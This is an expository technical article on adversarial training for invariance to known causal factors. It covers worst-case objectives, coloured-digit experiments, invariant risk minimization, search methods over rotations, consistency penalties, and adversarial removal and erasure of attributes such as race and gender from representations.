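# Adversarial training for invariance to known causal factors

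## What it means to make a model invariant to a known causal factor

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, on inputs altered to make the current model fail. In the standard form, each pixel of a photograph may become only very slightly brighter or darker. Researchers have also used larger, meaningful changes, such as rotating an object, repainting it, moving the lamp or replacing the background. Each of these changes a *causal factor*, a variable in the process that produced the input. If the factor should not affect the answer, training on the settings where the model does worst ought to teach it to ignore that factor.

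### Ordinary adversarial training

The standard method responds to a weakness of neural networks. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image that it had classified correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one optimisation problem. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training looks for the parameters that achieve

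$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the *perturbation set*, which contains every permitted change to an example. The maximum inside the brackets is the *inner search*, which looks for the change in $S$ that gives the current model the highest loss on each example. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the worst-case loss for an example is small, the loss under every other change in $S$ is small too, so no permitted change causes a wrong prediction.

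Mądry and colleagues worked with *norm-bounded perturbations*, changes to the raw input whose size stays below a limit under a fixed distance measure. Their measure was the largest change to any single pixel value. For the inner search they used projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the set, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has gone too far, and repeats:

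$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of steepest increase, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its signs, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the set. These steps are not guaranteed to reach the highest loss, because the loss has many separate peaks, but experiments suggest that they come close enough. Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached peaks of very similar height. They found this for small pixel changes, and it may not hold for other perturbation sets.

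The usual score for such a model is its *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under the worst change the evaluator finds in a stated set. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust model on a standard leaderboard, for changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore makes models more robust, but after a decade of research it still lowers their accuracy on unaltered photographs.

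Even perfect accuracy under norm-bounded perturbations of size 8/255 would not guarantee correct predictions on rotated or relit photographs. Rotating a picture by twenty degrees can change most of its pixels by far more than 8/255, and changing the background of a cow photograph to a beach also exceeds that bound.

### Content factors, nuisance factors and the coloured digits

To describe such changes one needs a model of where the picture came from. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, set out the simplest one in common use. It sorts the causal factors behind an input into two groups. *Content factors*, such as the shape of an animal, determine the correct label. *Nuisance factors*, such as the background, change the input and leave the correct label alone. As a graph, with arrows from cause to effect:

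content → label

content → input ← nuisance

The graph has no arrow from nuisance to label, but the two can still be associated in the data, often because a hidden common cause links nuisance and content. For example, cows live where grass grows, so most photographs of cows have green backgrounds. Such an association is called a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

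The field's standard toy example comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They took MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits, and labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone can predict at most 75% of them correctly. They then coloured the images red for label 1 and green for label 0, but reversed the colours for 20% of one training set, 10% of a second training set and 90% of the test set. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is usually wrong in testing.

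A network trained in the ordinary way on both training sets classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images got 73.5% right on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set. The shape was therefore learnable, but relying on colour gave a lower training error.

In this construction the label affects the colour, which adds an arrow from label to colour in the graph above. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces other versions of the coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label comes from a hidden common cause or from the choice of which images to keep. Colour is a nuisance factor in every version because repainting an image does not change its correct label.

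### Intervention and counterfactual invariance

Repainting is an *intervention*. Arjovsky and colleagues define the term for a system in which each variable has an equation describing how its causes produce it. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting the colour to red, for example, replaces the rule that made colour depend on the label with the fixed value "red".

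Observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge so that it reads zero does not change the pressure. Similarly, about 80% of the red images in the first training set of coloured digits have label 1, but if every image were painted red, about half would have label 1, just as before.

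An intervention describes what happens to a whole population, while a *counterfactual* describes how one observed case would have differed, such as how a particular image of handwriting would have looked in green, with the same writer, slant and stroke thickness. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point about backgrounds. Fixing the type of object, setting the background to "beach" and drawing samples may produce a variety of beach pictures, whereas the counterfactual is the original picture with only the background changed. A *factor perturbation* is a counterfactual change, meaning the difference in the input when one causal factor takes another value and the others stay the same.

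Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a requirement on models. Let $Z$ be the factor that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor $f$ has *counterfactual invariance* to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all values } z, z'.$$

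"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only on a set of cases with probability zero. The condition is strict because it applies to each example separately. A classifier might switch a tenth of the images from 0 to 1 and another tenth from 1 to 0 when they are repainted from red to green. Its overall share of 1s would be the same in either colour, but it would fail the definition because a fifth of its answers depend on the paint.

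The adversarial objective carries over once the search runs over values of the factor in place of small pixel changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z} L(\theta, x(z), y)\Big].$$

On the coloured digits, this worst-case objective reverses the ranking of the two obvious strategies. A classifier that uses only colour is right about 85% of the time on the pooled training data, while one that uses only shape is right at most 75% of the time. When the inner search chooses the colour, it can make the colour classifier wrong on every image, so that classifier's robust accuracy is zero. The shape classifier keeps its 75%, which is the highest robust accuracy possible, because an answer that is right in both colours cannot depend on colour. A model with low worst-case loss may still not be fully invariant, since it can be right in both colours but more confident in one. Many training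 recipes therefore add a term that penalises this difference directly.

### Which changes are valid

In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) use the causal graph to decide which changes a model should withstand. They divide the causes of an input into the target label, variables that can be artificially manipulated, and all remaining causes. For handwritten digits, rotation and position can be manipulated, while the writer's style is one of the remaining causes. A *valid perturbation* alters the input by intervening on the manipulable variables while keeping the label and the remaining causes the same. If the label normally influences a manipulated variable, as it does with the coloured digits, the intervention removes that influence.

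The definition excludes two kinds of change for different reasons. It excludes interventions on the label because they change the correct answer, so if a 3 is turned into an 8, a model that answers "8" is right. It excludes the remaining causes only because nobody in the application can manipulate them. Writing style, for example, is still a nuisance factor because it does not determine which digit someone wrote, and it would become manipulable if software could redraw a digit in another person's handwriting. Zhang and colleagues also count ordinary pixel attacks as interventions on a manipulable variable, which affects whether causal training should help against them.

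Invariance training works only if each factor is put in the right group. If a designer mistakenly lists the digit's shape among the factors to ignore, the model must give the same answer for a red 2 and a red 7. It can then use only colour, which gives the right answer 10% of the time in the test set. If the model must also be invariant to colour, it has to give the same answer for every image, and it is right half the time.

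That constant predictor satisfies every invariance requirement. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a prediction from no features is invariant but of little use. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with a penalty for dependence on negation words. When they set the penalty too high, the model returned the same answer for every input. Invariance is useful only alongside accuracy, and anyone who enforces it needs a reason to believe that the correct label stays the same when the factor changes.

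Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. Colour is a nuisance when reading digits but useful when judging whether a tomato is ripe. Some factors are partly a nuisance and partly useful. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the task is to predict whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and the supposed nuisance is the reviewer's sentiment. But a very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore that extra detail as well as the enthusiasm. No formula determines whether this is a loss or the purpose of invariance, and Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst's judgement in each case.

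### The other meaning of causal invariance

Much of the literature uses "causal invariance" in a different sense, to mean relying only on the causes of the label so that a predictor keeps working when conditions change. The best-known method of this kind is invariant risk minimization (IRM), for which Arjovsky and colleagues devised the coloured digits. IRM takes data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, countries or years, but no list of nuisance factors. It keeps the correlations that hold equally in all the environments. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows is unstable and the model should drop it.

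Formally, let $\Phi$ be a function that turns an input into features, $w$ a classifier that works on those features, and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The features must allow a single classifier on top of them to be the best possible one in every environment at once. In a three-variable example from the same paper, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives the same coefficient in every environment, while any regression that includes $X_2$ gives coefficients that shift with the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. On the coloured digits, a practical approximation of IRM got 70.8%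 accuracy in training and 66.9% in testing, although nobody had specified colour as the problem.

The two goals happen to agree on the coloured digits, but they need different information. If 10% of the images in each training set had broken the colouring rule, IRM would have had no evidence against colour and would have kept it. Counterfactual invariance to colour would still have ruled it out, and Veitch and colleagues point out that learning it requires data from only one environment. Guarding against the worst case over environments is also different from guarding against the worst case over the factor. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the largest error among the training environments amounts to minimising a weighted average of their errors. Colour predicts the label well in both training sets, so no weighting of the two would discourage a model from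 using it. To find the worst case over colour, the search has to change the colour of individual images.

Counterfactual invariance also differs from predicting only from causes of the label when the label is a cause of the input. For example, a film's star rating shapes the text of the review, which may contain no causes of the rating. Kaddour and colleagues note that a predictor restricted to causes then has no information to use. It still makes sense to require counterfactual invariance, so that replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" does not change the predicted rating. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) shows that when some causes of the outcome are unrecorded, predicting from the recorded ones alone can do worse than ordinary training, because it discards associations that stand in for the missing causes.

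IRM's record is mixed. The original guarantee covers linear models with enough sufficiently different environments. To examine what happens outside that case, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Kaddour and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that IRM often does no better than ordinary training. The latest results are better, at least under controlled conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three text-classification datasets through three mechanisms: a link driven by the label, a hidden common cause and biased selection. When they inverted the shortcut at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the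 training set, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training. They had built the environments so that the strength of the shortcut varied, which IRM needs and real data may not provide. Even then, finding a solution can be impractical. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems where exhaustive search finds the invariant structure from a modest amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

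### What it takes to know a factor

Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances, and contrast it with techniques that enforce known ones. Adversarial training over a named factor enforces a known one. "Known" can mean several things, and which meaning applies affects what training is possible.

The most useful kind of knowledge about a factor is a formula for changing it. Rotating an image by a given angle and turning a grey digit red, for example, are both short calculations. Such a formula is a *generator*, meaning that it produces the input as it would look with the factor changed. It works for any value of the factor, so an inner search can range over all of them. A learned model can serve as the generator where no formula exists, as with backgrounds or handwriting. It has to follow the three steps that Kaddour and colleagues give for any counterfactual: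 infer from the image everything about the case that should stay fixed, set the factor to its new value, and produce the image again.

Sometimes all we have is a label for the factor. For example, Veitch and colleagues use each review's star rating as a proxy for its sentiment. Nobody has the same review written with the opposite sentiment, so we can't search for an altered input or check counterfactual invariance directly. We can still penalise statistical dependence between the predictions and the recorded factor, but how closely this approximates counterfactual invariance has to be established by proof.

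Paired examples fall in between. Veitch and colleagues list several sources: direct edits such as swapping male names for female ones, generative models, and paid workers who rewrite a text. Each pair shows the model the same case under two values of the factor, and the model can be trained to make the same prediction for both. But if the set of pairs is fixed, the search for the worst case covers only the values already in the set.

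A formula or an edited pair does not automatically yield a true counterfactual. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) assumes that content can influence the nuisance factors but not the reverse, because otherwise changing the nuisance would change the content too. The method in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) also requires that the nuisance factors not influence one another. Outdoor photographs easily violate that condition. The sun's position determines both the brightness of a scene and the direction of its shadows, so a formula that darkens a noon photograph to simulate evening leaves the shadows as they were at noon.

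## How the training works

Suppose a designer wants an image classifier to ignore rotation and has a formula that rotates an image by any angle. Training then takes four steps.

1. Name the factor and fix the range of values the model should withstand, for example rotations of up to 30° either way.
2. Obtain a generator that produces $x(z)$, the input with the factor set to $z$.
3. For each training example, run the inner search: try values of $z$ in the range and keep the one on which the current model does worst.
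4. Update the model's parameters on the input that the search found, with or without a *consistency penalty*, a term that grows as the predictions for the original and the changed input move apart.

The designer does the first two steps once. The other two repeat for every batch of examples, because each update can change which setting is worst.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, showed that many training methods are special cases of this recipe. Their objectives fit into one formula:

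$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-a)\,L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; a\max_{z\in\mathcal Z} L(\theta,x(z),y) \;+\; \lambda\max_{z\in\mathcal Z} D\big(f_\theta(x(z)),f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal Z$ is the range of the factor, $f_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $D$ measures how far two predictions differ, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the ordinary loss placed on the worst input, with the rest placed on the original. Setting $a=1$ and $\lambda=0$ gives plain adversarial training over the factor. With $a=0$, the model learns the correct label from original inputs only, and only the penalty trains it to make the same prediction at every other setting of the factor. Setting $a=1/2$ weights both inputs equally, as is common in defences against pixel attacks.

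### The range and the generator

The range should cover the changes that leave the correct label the same. For images, Yang and colleagues suggest measuring it on people by finding the angles over which viewers still name the object correctly and about equally fast. However, a training photograph may already be tilted. If real photographs lie within 15° of upright, one tilted 15° to the left needs a turn of 30° to reach the other end of the range. Since nobody has recorded the tilt of each photograph, the search has to allow 30° in both directions for all of them, so it will sometimes turn a picture to 45°, further than any the model will be given in use. The training loss is then an upper bound on the loss that matters, and the model uses some of its capacity on cases that do not occur.

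For rotation and shifting, the generator is a short formula. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, move the pixel at position $(u,v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to

$$\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\delta u\\\delta v\end{bmatrix}.$$

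Three numbers, the angle $\varphi$ and the two shifts, describe every change in the set. Most pixels land between the points of the new image's grid, so the program interpolates between neighbours. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which the program has to fill. Engstrom and colleagues usually filled them with black, but in a side experiment they used a mirror image of the picture's edge. Models trained with one filling lost a significant amount of accuracy when tested with the other, because they had become robust only to rotated images with the kind of corner they were trained on. Choosing the filling at random for each training image largely fixed this, but developers have to notice such a by-product of the generator before they can vary it.

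### Searching for the worst setting

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to run the inner search. A *grid search* tries every combination of evenly spaced values. They used 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for 775 settings. A *worst-of-k* search draws $k$ settings at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. A *gradient search* uses projected gradient descent, as in ordinary adversarial training, but adjusts the three numbers that set the angle and shifts instead of thousands of pixels. It requires a differentiable generator, so that the program can calculate how a slightly larger angle would change the loss. The other two searches only require running the model and comparing losses.

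The methods differ greatly in training time. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and one backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters. Worst-of-10 takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, so training takes about six times as long. Using five gradient steps takes about the same time as worst-of-10, since each step needs a forward and a backward pass. A grid search multiplies the training time by nearly the number of grid points.

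| Search | Training time compared with ordinary training | How it misses the worst case | Accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model under this search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 to 1,000 times | The worst setting lies between grid points | 2.8% |
| Worst of 10 draws | About 6 times | No draw falls among the failing settings | 20.1% |
| Gradient steps | About 6 times for 5 steps | The climb ends on a low peak or a flat stretch | 62.7% (200 steps) |

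The last column comes from Engstrom and colleagues' tests of a model that classified 92.6% of unaltered images correctly. A lower figure means a better search, because every search attacked the same model over the same range.

Gradient steps work well for small pixel changes, where the peaks in the loss are of similar height, so the poor result of the gradient search here is surprising. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they saw many separate peaks, most of them low. On handwritten digits they also saw large flat areas, where the gradient is too small to guide the search. The small number of dimensions probably makes this worse. A search over thousands of pixels can usually find some direction that still increases the loss, but a search over a single angle can only increase or decrease that angle.

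If a share $q$ of the settings fools the model, all $k$ random draws miss those settings with probability $(1-q)^k$. With ten draws, that probability is 11% when a fifth of the settings fool the model and 82% when only one in fifty does. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had few failing settings, but for a sizeable minority at least a fifth of the grid failed. Misses matter less in training because every pass over the data makes new draws, so a setting missed in one pass may be drawn in a later one. Yang and colleagues gained less than one percentage point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by going from ten draws to twenty.

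Even the grid is only an approximation. When Yang and colleagues refined theirs from 775 to 7,500 settings, measured accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and dataset. A grid is also practical only for a few factors, since ten values for each of six factors make a million combinations.

A search that is too weak does more damage in testing than in training, because training only needs a steady supply of hard examples, while a claim about robust accuracy depends on finding the hardest one. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with five gradient steps per example. Its robust accuracy appeared to be 89.9% when they tested it with a gradient search, but fell to 69.7% with the grid search. Gradient search still worked well for training, and combined with a consistency penalty it produced some of their most robust models. It therefore makes sense to use a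 fast search for training and a slower, more thorough one for testing.

### Penalising disagreement

Yang and colleagues compared several choices for the penalty. The simplest is the extra loss that the worst setting causes:

$$R_{\text{loss}}=\max_z L(\theta,x(z),y)-L(\theta,x,y)$$

The penalty is the worst-case loss over settings $z$ minus the loss on the original input. Adding it to the original loss with weight $\lambda$ gives $(1-\lambda)L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_z L(\theta,x(z),y)$. At $\lambda=1$ this is plain adversarial training, and at $\lambda=1/2$ the original and worst-case inputs have equal weight. Above 1, the original loss has a negative weight, which rewards the model for doing worse on the original input, so $\lambda$ can't simply be increased to get more invariance. A penalty of zero shows only that no setting gives a higher loss than the original, and the prediction may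 still vary among settings that give a lower loss.

The other penalties compare the predictions themselves. One is the squared distance between the model's *logits*, the raw class scores before the model converts them into probabilities. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $p'_i$ on the changed input and $p_i$ on the original, then

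$$D_{\text{KL}}(p',p)=\sum_i p'_i\ln\frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Both penalties are zero only when the model gives the two inputs the same class probabilities. The squared distance also requires the same logits. Neither penalty uses the correct label, so without the ordinary loss a model could make both zero by giving every input the same output.

Several methods that other researchers had devised against pixel attacks turn out to be particular combinations of a search and a penalty:

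| Penalty | Setting that the search picks | Method it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss, $\lambda=1$ | Highest loss | Standard adversarial training |
| Squared distance between logits | Highest loss | Adversarial logit pairing (2018) |
| KL divergence | Largest divergence | TRADES (2019) |
| Any distance between predictions | A random draw | Close to the conditional variance penalty of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) |

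The choice between searching for the highest loss and searching for the largest divergence matters most when the model gets the original input wrong. Suppose it misreads an upright digit but reads the same digit correctly at 20°. The search for the highest loss may return the upright image itself, in which case the penalty is zero because the two images are identical. The search for the largest divergence returns the image at 20°, and the penalty pulls the two predictions towards each other. Whether they converge on the right answer depends on the ordinary loss. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the penalties improved robust accuracy whichever search they used, and even with random draws, which take the least computation.

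### An example with five angles

For example, a model that distinguishes two classes sees a single image at five angles. The loss is the usual one for classifiers, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

| Angle | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

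Ordinary training uses the upright image, whose loss is 0.05, so there is almost nothing to correct. Random augmentation picks one angle each time, and its loss averages 0.72. Adversarial training with a grid over the five angles always picks 40°, where the loss is 2.30. The expected loss for worst-of-k lies between these two, at 1.14 with two independent draws and 2.15 with ten. It is still below 2.30 with ten draws because they miss the 40° image about one time in nine.

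A model that gives each class a probability of 0.5 at every angle has a loss of 0.69 everywhere. Under random augmentation, this is close to the loss of the model above (0.69 against 0.72), but under the adversarial objective it is much lower (0.69 against 2.30). The worst-case objective therefore favours invariance, but it may also lead to a model that makes only low-confidence predictions if the model can't learn to recognise the tilted image.

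The KL penalty compares the prediction at 40°, which is 0.10 for the correct class and 0.90 for the other, with the upright prediction of 0.95 and 0.05:

$$0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.95}+0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx-0.23+2.60\approx2.38$$

With $\lambda=1$, the total is 2.43 if the ordinary loss uses the upright image and 4.68 if it uses the worst one. The divergence depends on the order of the two predictions, and is 1.99 with the upright one first. For the same pair, the extra loss is 2.25, and the squared distance between logits is 13.2 if the two logits for each image add up to zero. A weight that suits one penalty may therefore be far too strong for another. Yang and colleagues found that each penalty had its own best weight, though all of them beat training without a penalty over a wide range of weights.

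The model could reduce the KL penalty to zero by raising the prediction at 40° to 0.95 or by lowering the upright prediction to 0.10. The ordinary loss favors the first option, because the loss on the upright image would be 0.05 in that case and 2.30 in the other. Suppose that after some updates the prediction at 40° has risen to 0.60 and the others have not changed. The worst angle is now 30°, with a loss of 0.92, so the next search will select it. With a fixed set of difficult images prepared before training, the model would keep training on the 40° version.

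### Removing the factor with a rival network

The training described so far requires the changed input, but another kind of adversarial training needs only a record of the factor, such as the age group of each message's writer.

It divides the model into an *encoder* $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers called the *representation*, and a classifier $c$, which predicts the label from that list. A rival network $r$ receives the same list and learns to predict the factor $z$. Training improves the rival and at the same time changes the encoder so that the rival fails:

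$$\min_{h,c}\;\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(c(h(x)),y)-\lambda\,L(r(h(x)),z)\big]$$

Most implementations train the encoder and the adversary at the same time by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between them. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. This moves the encoder's weights in the direction that increases the adversary's loss.

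The method relies on the fact that if the representation contains no information about the factor, neither does anything computed from it alone, including the classifier's answer. This makes the answer statistically independent of the factor, which is a weaker property than counterfactual invariance. For example, if recoloring the images switches as many answers from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0, an adversary that sees only the answers cannot infer the color from them, even though some of the answers depend on it.

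Another problem arises when the factor and the label are correlated in the training data. With the coloured digits, for example, any representation that reveals the label also helps the adversary predict the colour, so the encoder could prevent this only by discarding information about the label. *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations* (Paul and Burlina, 2021) avoids this conflict by giving the adversary the correct label as an additional input. Label information in the representation then doesn't help the adversary, and the encoder has to remove only the information about the factor that the label doesn't already provide.

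For known nuisance factors, Controllable Adversarial Invariance (2017) uses gradient reversal in the form just described. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (2016) uses no rival network and instead builds independence between the factor and the representation into a statistical model of the data. Other methods work without a record of the factor. Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance (2018) splits the representation into two parts, one for predicting the label and one for everything else needed to rebuild the image, and makes the two tasks compete for information. Paul and Burlina first train an image generator to discover factors that vary in the data, then apply a rival network or a KL penalty to those factors. In a later comparison on traffic signs, Paul and Burlina (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation*, found that adding generated images to the training data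 worked better than either method, and that the rival network came second.

Factors that nobody has recorded are hard to separate because different sets of factors can describe the same data equally well. For example, two independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution can be plotted as the axes of a graph. Turning the axes by 45° gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal, but each is a mixture of the original factors. The data look the same in both descriptions, so they can't show which one is right. Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors*, adapt a similar proof to argue that methods for separating unrecorded factors need an additional signal. They use pairs of images for which the model is given the number of factors that differ, but not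 which ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits with coloured strokes and coloured backgrounds, using three background colours in training and three new ones in the test. In worst-case accuracy, an ordinary network scored 66.2%, Controllable Adversarial Invariance 63.2%, Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance 74.3% and Zhu and colleagues' method 90.4%. The adversarial network in Controllable Adversarial Invariance brought no benefit, even though it was given the factor's label. One likely reason is that it was trained on only three background colours, so it put no pressure on the encoder to discard traces of any others. Better separation of the factors explains only part of the 90.4%, because the score fell to 68.0% without a term that pulls together the representations of images of the same digit.

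### Why defeating one rival is not enough

The natural sign of successful training is that the rival's accuracy falls to chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) checked whether this sign is reliable. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages and used a rival to remove information about the writer's race, with dialect as a proxy for race. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The rival's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and stayed there.

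They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the *attacker*, to predict race from its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the rival and learned from the same messages. It scored 56.0% on an encoder whose rival scored 49.0%, while an attacker scored 64.5% on an encoder trained without a rival. Training against the rival had therefore removed more than half of the excess over chance, but the remainder did not show up in the rival's score. When the task was to predict whether a message mentioned another user, attackers predicting race, gender and age scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, again with the rivals near 50%.

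The adversary, the network trained to predict the factor from the representation, searches over functions and can miss the best predictor, just as a search over angles can miss the worst angle. Its failure shows only that one network, with its current parameters, can't predict the factor, whereas independence requires that no function can. Suppose the representation contains two numbers, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the factor depends on whether they are equal. An adversary that learns a weighted sum of the two ends up guessing, while one that multiplies them is right every time. The adversary also has to learn from an encoder that changes at every step, while an attacker trained afterward works with a fixed encoder. The objective also rewards the encoder for a high adversary loss, which can occur even when the representation reveals the factor. If the adversary is wrong nine times in ten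 about a two-valued factor, reversing its answers gives the correct value nine times in ten.

Stronger rivals helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the rival's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, but this did not reduce the leak of race in the sentiment task. Raising the weight $\lambda$ to 5 left the sentiment classifier at chance. Using five rivals at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network no longer learned its task. Attackers trained on most of the training messages could still predict the factor for the rest, so the encoder had not merely memorised how to remove the factor from those messages.

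*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on other authors and other kinds of text, to see whether such leaks generalize. Accuracy mostly fell to about 50%. An attacker that correctly identified the author's gender in 53.7% of messages from the original collection scored 52.6% on messages from 100 new authors, not significantly better than guessing. One of the exceptions was age in blogs, at 55.1%. The attackers had mostly learned patterns specific to one dataset, such as a word that happened to be more common among its younger authors. Even attackers on an encoder trained without an adversary failed to transfer, so there was little general information about gender or age to remove. The paper did not repeat the race experiment, where dialect leaves a much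 stronger trace and Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had scored 59.7% on messages the encoder had never seen.

Together the two studies suggest a stricter test, which trains new attackers after the encoder is finished and measures them on new data from more than one source. If an attacker succeeds, information remains in the representation, though the classifier may not use it. If an attacker fails, the representation may still contain information that this attacker did not find.

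In recent tests on language models, attackers can still recover some of the protected information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, ran several kinds of attacker on representations from BERT, an early language model, and used the result of the most successful one. They tested on the same Twitter tasks and on a set of short biographies, where the goal is to predict a person's profession without revealing gender. After the best of the earlier removal methods, attackers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The comparison included a rival-network method that retrains the language model itself. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also conclude that gradient reversal does not fully remove the protected information, and they call the general problem largely open.

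### Measuring dependence without a rival

Akbari and colleagues replace the single rival with a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It covers a whole family of smooth functions at once, summing up how strongly functions of the representation can vary together with functions of the factor. For $n$ examples the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH),$$

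where $K$ holds the similarity between every two representations, $L$ the similarity between their factor values, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The result is large when examples with similar representations tend to share a factor value. For suitable similarity measures, its true value over the whole population is zero exactly when representation and factor are independent. The encoder can minimise this number directly, without a second network to train against. In Akbari and colleagues' tests their method brought the attackers down to about chance on all three datasets, at some cost in accuracy on the main task.

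That cost raises the question of what else disappears along with the factor. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, answer it by adding a *decoder*, a network that must rebuild the original data $X$ from the cleaned representation $Z$ and the factor $C$. If $Z$ is independent of $C$ and the decoder still rebuilds $X$ perfectly, then $Z$ has lost the factor and nothing else. In information theory, $I$ stands for the information that two variables share and $H$ for the uncertainty about a variable. Because $X$ determines $C$ in their setting,

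$$I(X;Z)=I(C;Z)+I(X;Z\mid C)=0+H(X\mid C).$$

The first term is zero because $Z$ is independent of $C$. The second reaches its maximum because $Z$ and $C$ together determine $X$, so no other representation independent of $C$ can keep more information about $X$.

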